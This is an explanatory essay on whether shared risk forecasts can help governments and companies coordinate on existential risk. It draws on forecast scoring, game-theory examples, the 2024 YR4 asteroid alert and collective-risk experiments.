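# Can forecasting help humanity coordinate on reducing existential risk?

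## How a shared forecast could help governments and companies cooperate

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts some outcomes that humanity survives, such as a collapse of civilisation from which it never recovers. Bostrom thinks most of the danger over the next century comes from human activity, especially from technologies that people have yet to build. He thinks nature poses little of it, because humanity has already lived with asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years.

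Reducing existential risk requires somebody to hold back, but this rarely helps much unless others do the same. A government that stops a dangerous line of research gains little safety if a rival government continues it. A company that slows down to test its product may lose customers to a faster competitor. Some researchers hope that governments and companies might find it easier to hold back together if they shared a well-founded forecast of the probability of catastrophe.

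A short online essay, *Prediction as coordination*, distinguishes the hope that shared forecasts can help people cooperate from the more familiar case for forecasting, which is that skilled people can see further ahead than others. One of its examples is the grain futures market, where the price traders put on next year's wheat leads people who never meet to store roughly the right amount against a drought. The essay presents the idea as a rough one. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) applies it to AI forecasting systems, which "could help to align expectations between parties" if they have a strong enough track record.

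### How to grade a forecaster

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give, say, a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Weather forecasters were among the first to check their calibration. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) compared 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed. When the forecast chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

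Calibration alone is a weak test. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster can say 30% every morning, be perfectly calibrated, and help nobody decide whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. Take someone who gave 70% to an event that happened and 10% to an event that did not:

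(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01

Brier score = (0.09 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.05

Saying 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Brier's original version adds the gap for "no rain" to the gap for "rain", so its values are twice as large.)

The score also gives forecasters less reason to bluff than negotiators have, because forecasters can expect to score best by reporting what they believe. This matters more between rivals than in weather forecasting. Forecasters who write down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them are, in Brier's phrase, "fooling nobody but" themselves. For example, someone who thinks rain has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 from saying 30% and a worse score, 0.30, from saying 0%.

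In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities on set questions, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments on short-run questions. In July 2026 an AI model matched them on a benchmark run by a forecasting research group, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

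A prediction market gets its probabilities from trading. People buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and if a contract worth one dollar trades at 12 cents, observers can read the price as a 12% chance. Markets suit existential risk badly. Bostrom pointed out in an earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, that a bet on human extinction could never pay, whether one won or lost. And on questions that take months or years to settle, polls of forecasters tend to beat markets, according to Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. (Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, ran the research that identified the superforecasters.)

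Policymakers mostly need conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if a stated event or policy occurs. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance of a catastrophe if two governments sign a treaty and the chance if they do not. Such forecasts can mislead policymakers about cause and effect. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of an American election: forecasters might rightly expect a weak economy if the Democrats win, merely because a weak economy turns voters against a Republican president. Similarly, if governments sign a treaty only after something has frightened them, the world with a treaty will look more dangerous than the world without one, even if the treaty helps. Karger and colleagues would ask forecasters to imagine that the policy takes effect at once with everything else unchanged. This comes closer to estimating the policy's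 effect, but they acknowledge that nobody can ever score the answers, because the imagined scenario never happens.

### What the number would replace

Governments and companies mostly discuss danger in words. Two governments can sign a statement that a technology carries a "serious risk" while one has 3% in mind and the other 20%, and discover the difference only when they have to give something up to limit the risk. A number leaves out most of the reasoning behind it, as *Prediction as coordination* acknowledges, but everyone reads it the same way and can see when it changes.

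People arguing about danger also cite opposing worst cases. One side describes an engineered plague, and the other describes its enemy mastering the technology first. Neither side gives a probability for its scenario, so the more vivid one tends to be more persuasive.

The people who make the estimates may have reasons to bias them. A company has reasons to judge its own product safe and, if it has fallen behind, to judge the leader's product dangerous. Campaigners can also be tempted to distort forecasts, for example by exaggerating extreme climate events to win support for a carbon tax. Karger and colleagues, who give this example, want to keep forecasting separate from advocacy. If policymakers ignore every risk below 1%, researchers should teach them to take small probabilities seriously rather than adjust the forecasts.

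### Five steps from an estimate to a decision

For a shared estimate to produce joint restraint, five things have to happen:

1. A credible estimate of the danger exists.
2. Each party believes it.
3. Each party knows that the others believe it.
4. The estimate bears on a choice that the parties face.
5. It changes that choice.

The process stops if any of its five steps fails. If each step had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, all five would succeed about a third of the time.

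A shared forecast can help governments and companies cooperate only if it is credible, and *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction caused by AI are not. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no agreed theory, so the paper regards the published figures as guesses.

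A good record on ordinary questions does not show that a forecaster can estimate very small risks accurately. The critics imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet someone would need about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure of seeing the difference in their Brier scores.

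Bostrom had already acknowledged that such estimates "rely heavily on subjective judgment", but he drew a different conclusion, that a risk that is hard to quantify may still be large. An analysis might estimate the probability of a disaster at one in a million. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis is badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 1%, the possibility of error alone adds one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. This is a fair reason not to treat an unquantified risk as zero, but it does not provide an estimate of that risk.

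Current estimates differ a good deal. The Forecasting Research Institute asks several leading AI models for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. In September 2026, their median estimate for the period to 2050 was 6%, with individual models between 1.5% and 7.5%. A panel of human experts, asked a similar question a few months earlier, gave 2%. How much the gap matters depends on the decision. A government that would act only above 10% would not act on any of these estimates, but if its threshold were 5%, its decision would depend on which estimate it used.

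Governments and companies can see the same forecast and still not believe it. Experts and superforecasters have spent months trying to persuade each other about the risk of extinction and still ended up with very different estimates. The two critics argue that governments face a further difficulty, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a forecaster's track record doesn't provide one. They accept companies using such forecasts privately but object to basing public policy on them. The trusted AI forecasters that Forethought hopes for would face the same objection, since a government would have to explain why it trusts the AI, and a rival government might well ask who built it.

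A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Prediction as coordination* borrows an illustration from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. People who smell smoke in a crowded room may stay seated because everyone else does. An alarm adds little information, but it lets them all get up at once without embarrassment because each of them knows that the others heard it too. A secret intelligence estimate can persuade one government without creating common knowledge, but a forecast published by a body that several governments trust might create it.

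A shared forecast should bear on a specific decision. The probability that AI destroys humanity by 2100 is of little use to a minister deciding whether to license a particular system. The minister needs to know how much the decision would change the probability of disaster. Karger and colleagues measure this as the probability without the policy minus the probability with it, and they would rank policies by that difference per dollar spent. For the same money, halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 then counts for a hundred times as much as halving a risk of 1 in 100,000.

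A forecast can be accurate without changing what a decision-maker does. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a trader who spent about a year as the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold argues that charitable donors have put close to $100 million into forecasting and that few better decisions have resulted. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that forecasts have informed some very important decisions, but that much of the evidence is confidential. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it, so the sceptic's case is stronger on the public record.

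One way to get governments and companies to act on a forecast is to have them agree on the response in advance. They can set a trigger, which is a level of probability or capability at which a stated response begins. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes such triggers for AI companies, based on forecasts by evaluators with access to the companies' internal research.

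### Two states and a dangerous project

A simple example shows what a shared estimate can do at best. Two states each have a project that could cause a catastrophe. Restraining its project lowers a state's payoff by 10. The danger is removed only if both states restrain their projects. Otherwise, a catastrophe happens with probability p and lowers each state's payoff by 100.

If a state expects the other to show restraint, it faces a certain loss of 10 from restraint and an expected loss of 100 × p from racing, so restraint is better if p is above 10%. If it expects the other to race, it should race too, whatever the value of p, because it would lose 10 by showing restraint without reducing the danger. So both states must put the probability above 10% for mutual restraint to be stable, meaning that neither would gain by abandoning it alone.

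Suppose one state puts the risk at 3% and the other at 20%. The confident state expects to lose 3 by racing, which is less than the 10 it would lose by holding back, so it races. The worried state would rather lose 10 through mutual restraint than face an expected loss of 20. But it can see that the other state will race, and holding back alone would raise its expected loss to 30, so it races too. Both states have acted sensibly on their own beliefs, but the worried one still faces the danger it wanted to remove.

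If both states now receive a credible forecast of 12%, each prefers to restrain as long as the other does, because it loses 10 by restraining and 12 by racing. This is a coordination game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to. Cooperation is possible but requires a lot of trust. If a state thinks the other will restrain with probability q, it loses 10 + 12 × (1 − q) on average by restraining and 12 by racing. Restraint is the better choice only if q is above 10/12, or about 83%. At a shared estimate of 20%, the trust required falls to 50%. Cooperation is therefore fragile if the estimate is just above 10%, but can survive some suspicion if the estimate is much higher.

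This is also why each state needs to know that the other shares its estimate. If both have raised their estimates to 12% but each believes the other's is still 3%, each will expect the other to race, and so both will race.

Forecasters also have to be asked the right question. The 12% is the chance of catastrophe if any state races. A forecaster asked only for the chance of catastrophe will allow for the possibility that the states restrain themselves, and if she thinks that is as likely as not, she will answer 6%. A minister who mistakes this for the risk of racing will conclude that restraint is not worth 10. The more likely forecasters think restraint is, the lower the overall figure will be and the easier it will be to misread.

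If the credible forecast is 5%, each state expects to lose 5 by racing and 10 by showing restraint, so both give up restraint. If vague alarm had previously led both to assume 20%, the forecast would end a working agreement. By their own standards, they are right to drop it if the 5% is sound and 100 is a fair measure of the loss. The second condition is doubtful for existential risks, because Bostrom argues that the loss includes all the generations that would otherwise have lived. If each state set the loss at 1,000, restraint would be worthwhile at any probability above 1%, so both would still choose it at 5%. But they would then need forecasters who can distinguish 0.5% from 2%, and scoring past forecasts gives little help with probabilities that low.

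The example also assumes that both states care about the same things to the same degree. Karger and colleagues describe two factions with identical values, one of which sees a 1-in-1,000 chance that new destructive technology outpaces the defences against it, while the other sees a 999-in-1,000 chance. Once their beliefs converge, so do the policies they favour. The researchers acknowledge that real opponents are unlikely to have such closely matched values. If one state lost 15 from restraint instead of 10, it would favour restraint only when the risk was above 15%. With a shared forecast of 12%, the two states would still disagree, but over interests rather than facts. That may still be progress, because the state that loses less from restraint could offer to compensate the other for part of its loss.

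### When racing alone pays

The example so far assumes that neither state gains anything by getting ahead. Suppose instead that a state gains 15, perhaps in military advantage or sales, if it races while the other restrains. A state that expects the other to restrain then loses 10 if it also restrains and has an expected loss of 100 × p − 15 if it races, so it restrains only if p is above 25%.

With both states at 12%, the expected results for each state are these:

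| What happens | With no gain from racing alone | With a gain of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | −10 | −10 |
| This state races, the other restrains | −12 | +3 |
| Both race | −12 | −12 |
| This state restrains, the other races | −22 | −22 |

In the right-hand column, a state does better by racing whether the other restrains (+3 against −10) or races (−12 against −22). So both race and end at −12, although both agree that joint restraint, at −10, would have been better. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all cooperated. The dilemma arises at every shared estimate between 10% and 25%. Neither state is misinformed, and a more accurate or more widely trusted forecast would not change the outcome unless it moved the estimate past 25%.

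Agreement on the odds can therefore turn a disagreement into a coordination game, but removing a prisoners' dilemma requires the states to change the payoffs. At 12%, a guaranteed penalty of more than 13 for racing alone would make restraint worthwhile again. So would inspections that expose a cheat early enough to cut its gain from 15 to less than 2. Forethought likewise lists tools for verifying and enforcing treaties separately from forecasting tools, reasoning that parties who would all welcome an agreement may still not trust one another to keep it. A forecast can still help in such a case by giving the states a reason to pay for inspectors and a rough idea of how large the penalty must be.

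Eight cases give evidence on how well the chain holds in practice. They are the warning about asteroid 2024 YR4; laboratory games in which groups know the odds of a shared loss; the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose statements of likelihood governments approve; arms and technology races; the Pentagon's prediction market on Middle Eastern events, cancelled in 2003; forecasting tournaments inside intelligence agencies; the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament; and the use of forecasts in decisions about advanced AI. Forecasting worked best in the asteroid case. The later cases involve higher stakes, and much less about them is settled.

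## Asteroid 2024 YR4: a shared probability tied to agreed responses

On 27 December 2024, a survey telescope in Chile detected an asteroid that had passed Earth two days earlier and was already moving away. Astronomers named it 2024 YR4 and soon calculated about a 0.05% chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. That chance had risen to 3.1% by 18 February, but a week later it was close to zero.

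The asteroid is about 60 metres across and could have devastated a city, but it never threatened humanity's survival. The episode still comes close to what advocates of shared forecasts hope for, because governments worldwide received the same probability of impact and space agencies had agreed years earlier what the response should be.

In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Borzych (2025) reconstructed the events for NASA's planetary defence office from interviews with 36 experts and about 900 emails. He was a US Air Force colonel on a fellowship in that office, so his account is in-house, though he is frank about several failures.

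### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

| Date | Chance of hitting Earth | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% | Discovery and first calculations |
| 27 January 2025 | 1.1% to 1.4% | All three calculating centres pass 1% |
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% | First formal notice |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | NASA's estimate peaks |
| 24 February 2025 | 0.004% | Final notice |

A telescope measures where an asteroid appears against the stars. Each measurement has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the data. Projected eight years ahead, those small differences grow into hundreds of thousands of kilometres. Analysts can draw a large random sample from the orbits that fit, follow each one to 2032 and count how many hit Earth. If 13 in 1,000 do, the probability of impact is 1.3%. (NASA's system finds the same share by a method that needs less computing.)

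On the day of the possible impact, the positions the asteroid could occupy form a long, thin line. Suppose the line is 1,270,000 km long, every point on it is equally likely, and Earth, which is about 12,700 km wide, lies on it. Earth then covers 1% of the line, so the probability of impact is 1%. If new observations cut the line to a third of its length and Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 3%. If later observations shorten the line so that it misses Earth, the probability drops to zero. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) described this pattern as typical, and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* explains the rise in 2024 YR4's impact probability the same way.

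A rising probability does not mean that the next estimate will be higher, because analysts who expected later estimates to be higher on average should already have raised the current one. NASA's staff understood this at the time. On 22 January Paul Chodas, who directs the NASA centre that calculates the probability, thought it might reach 4–5% "before (hopefully) dropping to zero".

The estimated chance of impact fell sharply once large telescopes took over tracking the asteroid. By mid-February it had become too faint for most observatories, and a full Moon had stopped observations for about a week. ESA's estimate peaked at 2.8% on 18 February, and new measurements from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved it the next day. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) put the chance at 1 in 26,000 in its *Final Notification* (2025).

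The asteroid could still have hit the Moon. NASA first put the probability at 1.7%, and it had risen to 4.3% by June 2025. Ground telescopes could not see the asteroid again until 2028, but the James Webb Space Telescope found it in February 2026. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) calculated in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* that it will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km. IAWN announced on its *2024 YR4* page on 5 March 2026 that the lunar risk was over.

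Those observations also help show whether the forecast was credible. A single miss is weak evidence that 3.1% was right, because someone who had given 0.1% would have expected a miss too. But the orbit model also predicts where the asteroid will appear in the sky, and astronomers can check that each time they observe it. After eight months out of sight, the asteroid was only half a standard deviation from its predicted position. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked repeatedly in this way, which is one reason critics of AI forecasts treat asteroids as an exception.

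### Three centres, three calculations

Three centres calculated the probability separately: NASA's in California, ESA's in Italy, and NEODyS, a privately owned service also in Italy. They all used observations from one clearing house, the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, but each used its own software and decided for itself which observations to trust, so they could catch one another's calculation mistakes. To catch mistakes in the measurements, the network wanted two or three telescopes observing in each period.

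The centres' first estimates were about 0.05% and within 20% of one another, but they later diverged. Around 21 January, NASA's estimate was about 0.5%, NEODyS's was 0.89% and ESA's was 0.99%, just below the level that would require a warning. The analysts compared how much weight they had given to each observation, which observations they had discarded and how they had handled timing errors. They agreed to check each other's data but keep their own methods. *The Impact Hazard Assessment for Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* records that on 27 January NASA's estimate was 1.2%, ESA's was 1.1% and NEODyS's was 1.4%.

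The estimates differed again at the peak, when NASA gave 3.1%, ESA 2.8% and NEODyS 2.3%. The differences didn't affect the agreed response, because all three estimates were well above 1% and well below 10%, the levels at which that response changed. Parties that share a trigger don't need to agree on an exact estimate if their estimates fall on the same side of it.

Having three centres also protected the forecast from disruption. In January, wildfires closed the NASA laboratory that houses the California centre, and 150 of its staff lost their homes. One of the centre's analysts kept the calculations going from Idaho, while the two Italian centres continued as usual.

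The centres published their results online, where any government could watch the probability change and know that others could see it too. The United Nations' space office sent the first notice to every member state. IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025) lists participants from the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and Japan, among others. In Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses*, Patrick Michel, a member of that committee, said the countries discussing the asteroid included many "who currently do not get along super well".

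### Triggers agreed in 2017

Two international bodies, both set up on the UN's recommendation, handle asteroid threats. IAWN is a network of observers and analysts, with 61 signatories from 28 countries in early 2025, and issues warnings. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together some 20 space agencies to advise on missions that could deflect or destroy an asteroid. In February 2017 the planning group accepted a set of triggers, which appear in SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*:

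| Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time to impact | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | Over 10 metres | No limit given | The warning network issues a warning |
| Above 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years | The planning group starts planning possible missions |
| Above 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years | Emergency planning on the ground begins |

SMPAG described the 1% level as a compromise between alarming people too readily and warning them too late. Ground planning starts at a higher probability because officials first need a fairly clear idea of which places are at risk. The low size limit for ground planning reflects the 2013 explosion over Chelyabinsk, Russia, when an asteroid about 18 metres across damaged thousands of buildings and injured some 1,500 people.

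Issuing warnings at 1% but waiting until 10% to plan evacuations avoids much needless work. If the probabilities are well calibrated, one in a hundred of the asteroids that reach 1% will hit Earth, as will one in ten of those that go on to reach 10%. So at most one in ten of the asteroids that reach 1% will go on to reach 10%, and officials who issue warnings at 1% will seldom have to draw up evacuation plans.

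Descriptions of even a short list of triggers can differ. The 2017 text sets no time limit for the 1% warning, but *About the International Asteroid Warning Network* gives a limit of 20 years and *The Impact Hazard Assessment* gives 50. The difference did not matter for an impact less than eight years away, but it might have mattered for one 30 years away. AI companies have since adopted similar triggers in their safety frameworks, mostly using levels of capability instead of probabilities.

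### What the two bodies did

Two days after all three centres' estimates passed 1%, the warning network followed its rule and sent out its first formal notice of a possible impact, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). The notice gave a probability of 1.3%, a size of 40–90 metres and possible blast damage up to 50 km from the point of impact. The network also warned that the probability might climb to some tens of percent by April, though it would more likely fall back below 1%. On 4 February the network's committee decided to notify governments again if the probability passed 10%, dropped below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view.

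The forecast also changed what astronomers did. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) counts 504 observations from 63 stations in less than six months. When only the largest telescopes could still see the asteroid, the network helped observers share their schedules to avoid wasting scarce telescope time on duplicate observations. Astronomers also won time on the James Webb telescope with a proposal they had submitted while an impact was still possible.

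The planning group did less than its trigger called for. According to Borzych, the asteroid met all three conditions for mission planning. But on 5 February the group judged it "premature to develop specific recommendations for space missions" and postponed the question until late April or early May, unless the threat grew before then. Borzych explains that the triggers were only recommended guidance. Kofler, in *Near Earth Asteroids*, writes that the asteroid met the group's thresholds "for monitoring", a milder term than the 2017 text uses.

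Waiting was sensible because new observations were likely to settle the matter within weeks, and the agencies expected to lose little time if the observations did not. But the 2017 text did not provide for waiting, so the agencies made that choice themselves in February 2025. If some of them had profited from the danger, the same freedom would have let them delay for worse reasons.

### What NASA's review found wanting

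Radar might have ended the alarm before most governments heard of it. It measures an asteroid's distance far more precisely than an ordinary telescope can, but only while the asteroid is close. NASA's Goldstone radar in California could have observed the asteroid until about 29 December, but its three operators were away for the holidays, and nobody had alerted them because the asteroid's importance was only just becoming clear. The larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, could have tracked it for a few days longer. Borzych reports that by 2 January, Arecibo alone could have matched the precision that other telescopes reached only in May.

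Astronomers who study the size and composition of asteroids also heard about 2024 YR4 too late to observe it at its brightest. No automatic system alerted them. Some observatories sent in measurements that relied on outdated star catalogues or lacked margins of error, so the analysts had to discount or discard them. Borzych also found that NASA's planetary defence office had few staff, and that very few people anywhere can do the most advanced orbit calculations.

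Borzych also found that participants in past exercises began planning missions when an asteroid reached level 1 on the Torino scale, a public scale of impact hazard. Asteroids reach that level two or three times a year. When 2024 YR4 reached level 3, the agencies still thought planning premature. He recommends changing the exercises to match what people really do. That would make them more realistic, but it would also remove a rare chance to practise the harder decisions.

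There will probably be more alarms. Borzych expects two new observatories, one on the ground and one in space, to increase asteroid discoveries about tenfold, although they may also rule out many dangerous orbits faster. Kathryn Kumamoto, who leads planetary defence work at an American nuclear laboratory, told Scientific American that 2024 YR4 alone "easily overwhelmed everything else that we were doing".

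### Why the parties acted together

A physical model let the centres settle their differences without weighing one expert's intuition against another's. When their estimates diverged, they could trace the gap to particular observations, and new data soon showed which centre was closer.

No government or company would have gained much by ignoring 2024 YR4, whereas a state can gain an advantage by racing while its rival holds back. None therefore had a strong reason to dispute the estimated probability of impact.

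The first response also required very little. Sending a notice and pointing a telescope was a tiny sacrifice compared with giving up a valuable project, and an observatory in Chile improved the estimate whether or not others acted. The response was therefore worthwhile at a 1% chance of impact, and the astronomers did not have to trust one another very much.

The agencies had also set their response thresholds before anyone knew who would be in danger. In January 2025 the possible impact points ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia. This corridor included Lagos and Mumbai but no part of the United States. If governments had started negotiating thresholds then, those in the corridor would have wanted early action, while those likely to pay for it would have had reason to insist on a higher probability.

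One episode can't show which of these conditions mattered most, but cost may have played a part. The trigger for sending a warning worked exactly as written, while the agencies put off the trigger for planning missions, which would have cost more.

### The decisions nobody had to make

In early February, analysts saw a real possibility that the asteroid would fade from view while its probability of impact was still above 1%. No better estimate would then have been available until 2028, when governments would have had only four years left to act. In Kumamoto's view, waiting that long would have been too risky.

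Governments had few good options for deflecting the asteroid. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit, the only test of deflection so far. Simulations at Kumamoto's laboratory suggest that one such spacecraft could push a 90-metre asteroid off course, but the shift would take ten years to build up. A one-megaton nuclear explosion could vaporise a 100-metre asteroid, but international law forbids the use of nuclear weapons in space. Governments might have had to start building a mission against an asteroid that would probably miss Earth.

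It is unclear who would have paid for a mission to deflect the asteroid. The 2017 triggers determine only when agencies study missions, and the planning group can only advise. The United States leads the field but lay outside the risk corridor. Scientific American reports that some specialists wondered whether it would have helped freely, asked for something in return or left the countries at risk to deal with the asteroid themselves. This is speculation, but the conflict of interest is real. Nigeria and the United States could both have accepted a 3% chance of impact and still disagreed about who should spend billions of dollars in response.

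It is also unclear who could have ordered a mission. In 2016 Drube and Harris, in *Legal Issues in Planetary Defense*, asked the planning group at what UN level national representatives could authorise one, and whether a state needs permission to defend itself. Byers, Boley and Hook (2023), in *Planetary Defence Decision Tree*, think that who decides could affect the outcome more than the choice of mission. *Responsibility to defend Earth as a core principle* warns that the present system has no adequate way to stop a powerful state from launching an unwanted mission on its own. After the 2025 alarm, *Enabling Planetary Defense* (2026) still called for explicit rules on who has the mandate to act.

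A failed deflection mission could also harm a country that had been safe. Deflection moves the expected point of impact along the corridor until it passes the edge of the Earth. If the push is too weak, the asteroid still hits, but somewhere else, so a mission meant to save Lagos might end with an impact near Mumbai.

A state that launches a spacecraft is absolutely liable for damage it causes on the ground. But lawyers disagree about whether an asteroid counts as a space object once a spacecraft has pushed it, since nobody launched the asteroid. SMPAG (2021) reported on the work of a legal group it had set up five years earlier, and the International Astronautical Federation's 2026 congress still had talks on liability and on whether deflection craft are weapons. A government outside the corridor has a reason to leave the asteroid alone if it might have to pay for damage after a failed deflection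 but would owe nothing for not trying.

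## Experiments with groups that know the odds of a catastrophe

Acting on the first asteroid warning cost governments very little. Experimenters have studied what happens when prevention is expensive. They give small groups real money, tell them how likely a shared loss is, and let each person decide how much to pay towards preventing it. Everyone hears the same odds and knows that the others have heard them too. The experimenters have then supplied the first three of the five steps from an estimate to a decision, so a bad or disputed forecast can't explain why a group fails to prevent the loss.

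### The collective-risk game

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the best-known experiment of this kind in 2008, in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Thirty groups of six students played ten rounds each. Every student started with €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each round, without talking to the others. If the fund reached €120 by the end, the students kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they ran a known risk of losing all of it.

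| Risk of losing everything if the group misses €120 | Average left per student if nobody pays | Left per student if everyone pays €2 a round | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The students clearly responded to the odds, and most groups had little reason to pay at the two lower risks. At a 10% risk, a student who paid nothing could expect to keep €36, so those groups were right to give up on the target. At 50%, paying and not paying were worth the same on average. Giving up left a group's members much worse off only at 90%.

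Yet half of the groups failed even when the risk was 90%. "All groups should have made it," Milinski told the news agency IPS, which reported that some students stopped paying in the hope that others would make up the difference. The economist Scott Barrett gives another explanation in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2012), which points out that the students could not communicate. At a 90% risk they were playing a coordination game. A student who expects the other five to pay €100 between them does best to add the last €20, but one who expects them to give up should give up too. The group needs a way to settle on one of these outcomes.

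Later evidence supports Barrett. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) gave ten groups the same target of €120 but let players propose a group total before the first and sixth rounds. These proposals were not binding, yet all ten groups reached the target. Communication may not explain the whole improvement, because the researchers also replaced the 90% chance of losing everything with a guaranteed loss of 90%.

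A group can reach its target without sharing the cost fairly. The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) describes a newer version of the game, in which about 40% of players paid very little and relied on the others' fear of a shared loss. While the target was still within reach, the others' best option was to cover the gap, so those who paid least often went home with the most money. Some groups also faced smaller losses during the game if they fell behind. They paid more just before these losses were due, then cut back again, and were no more likely than other groups to reach the target. The Society thinks such free riders are probably as common in real life, but the behavior of students is weak evidence about governments.

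### Known and unknown danger thresholds

In these games, the threshold is the smallest total contribution that prevents the catastrophe, and Milinski's students knew it was €120. People facing real dangers seldom know the threshold so exactly. Scientists may be sure that a danger threshold exists, a point beyond which a catastrophe is set off, but able to give only a wide range for where it lies.

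Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether it matters what people are uncertain about. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into 40 groups of ten. Players contributed poker chips, which they bought from two accounts:

- Account A held €1 and paid for up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each.
- Account B held €10 and paid for up to ten expensive chips at €1 each.

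Each player also had €20 in reserve, which could cover losses but not buy chips. Every chip in the common pool earned each of the ten players €0.05. If the pool fell short of the threshold, each player lost €15. The chips stood for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, but the instructions did not mention the climate.

In the simplest version, players knew that the threshold was 150 chips. They could reach it if each spent €6 to contribute ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. Leaving aside the €20 reserve, each player would then finish with €12.50, compared with −€4 if nobody contributed.

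The other versions added uncertainty. In one, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In another, the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips. In the last, both were uncertain. Every value in a range was equally likely, and a spinning wheel on the screen picked one after the players had contributed. Before contributing, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding. After five practice rounds with changing partners, each group played once for money.

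| What players did not know | Average total proposed | Average total contributed | Outcome in ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 avoided catastrophe |
| The size of the loss | 149 | 156 | 10 avoided catastrophe |
| The threshold | 166 | 77 | Catastrophe certain for 9, 93% likely for 1 |
| Both | 167 | 80 | Catastrophe certain for 7, 80–91% likely for 3 |

The four groups with some chance of escape were all unlucky when the wheel spun, so every group with an unknown threshold suffered a catastrophe. In each of the two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold, one player had contributed far less than pledged. When players did not know the threshold, 82% contributed less than they had pledged, or 75% if the loss was uncertain too.

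The students understood the odds. When Barrett and Dannenberg asked them afterwards to guess the threshold, their average guess was close to 150, the middle of the range. Students who were cautious about risk contributed about as much as the rest.

### What one more chip is worth

Suppose a group facing the range from 100 to 200 has contributed 150 chips, which leaves a 50% chance of catastrophe. One player is thinking of buying another expensive chip for €1. The range is 100 chips wide, so one more chip would cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point.

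Value to the buyer = 0.01 × €15 + €0.05 = €0.20

Value to all ten players = 10 × €0.20 = €2.00

The group gains €1 from the purchase, but the buyer loses €0.80. Every player faces the same payoffs, so each would rather leave the expensive chips to the others. If they all bought every chip they could, the danger would disappear and each would finish with €10. The players are in a prisoners' dilemma even though they all know the correct probabilities and know that the others do too.

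When players know the threshold, the chip that reaches it is worth far more. If the group has 149 chips and needs 150, the next one removes the danger and is worth €15.05 to its buyer. Nobody has to punish players who hold back, because holding back brings on the catastrophe. As Barrett puts it, "nature herself enforces an agreement". Uncertainty about the damage does not weaken this incentive. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, it is still €15 on average, so the 150th chip is still worth buying.

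Forecasts of how much restraint would prevent a catastrophe may therefore matter more for cooperation than forecasts of exactly how bad it would be, provided everyone agrees that the catastrophe would do far more harm than the restraint. The two states with dangerous projects were in an easier position because they already knew how much restraint would be enough.

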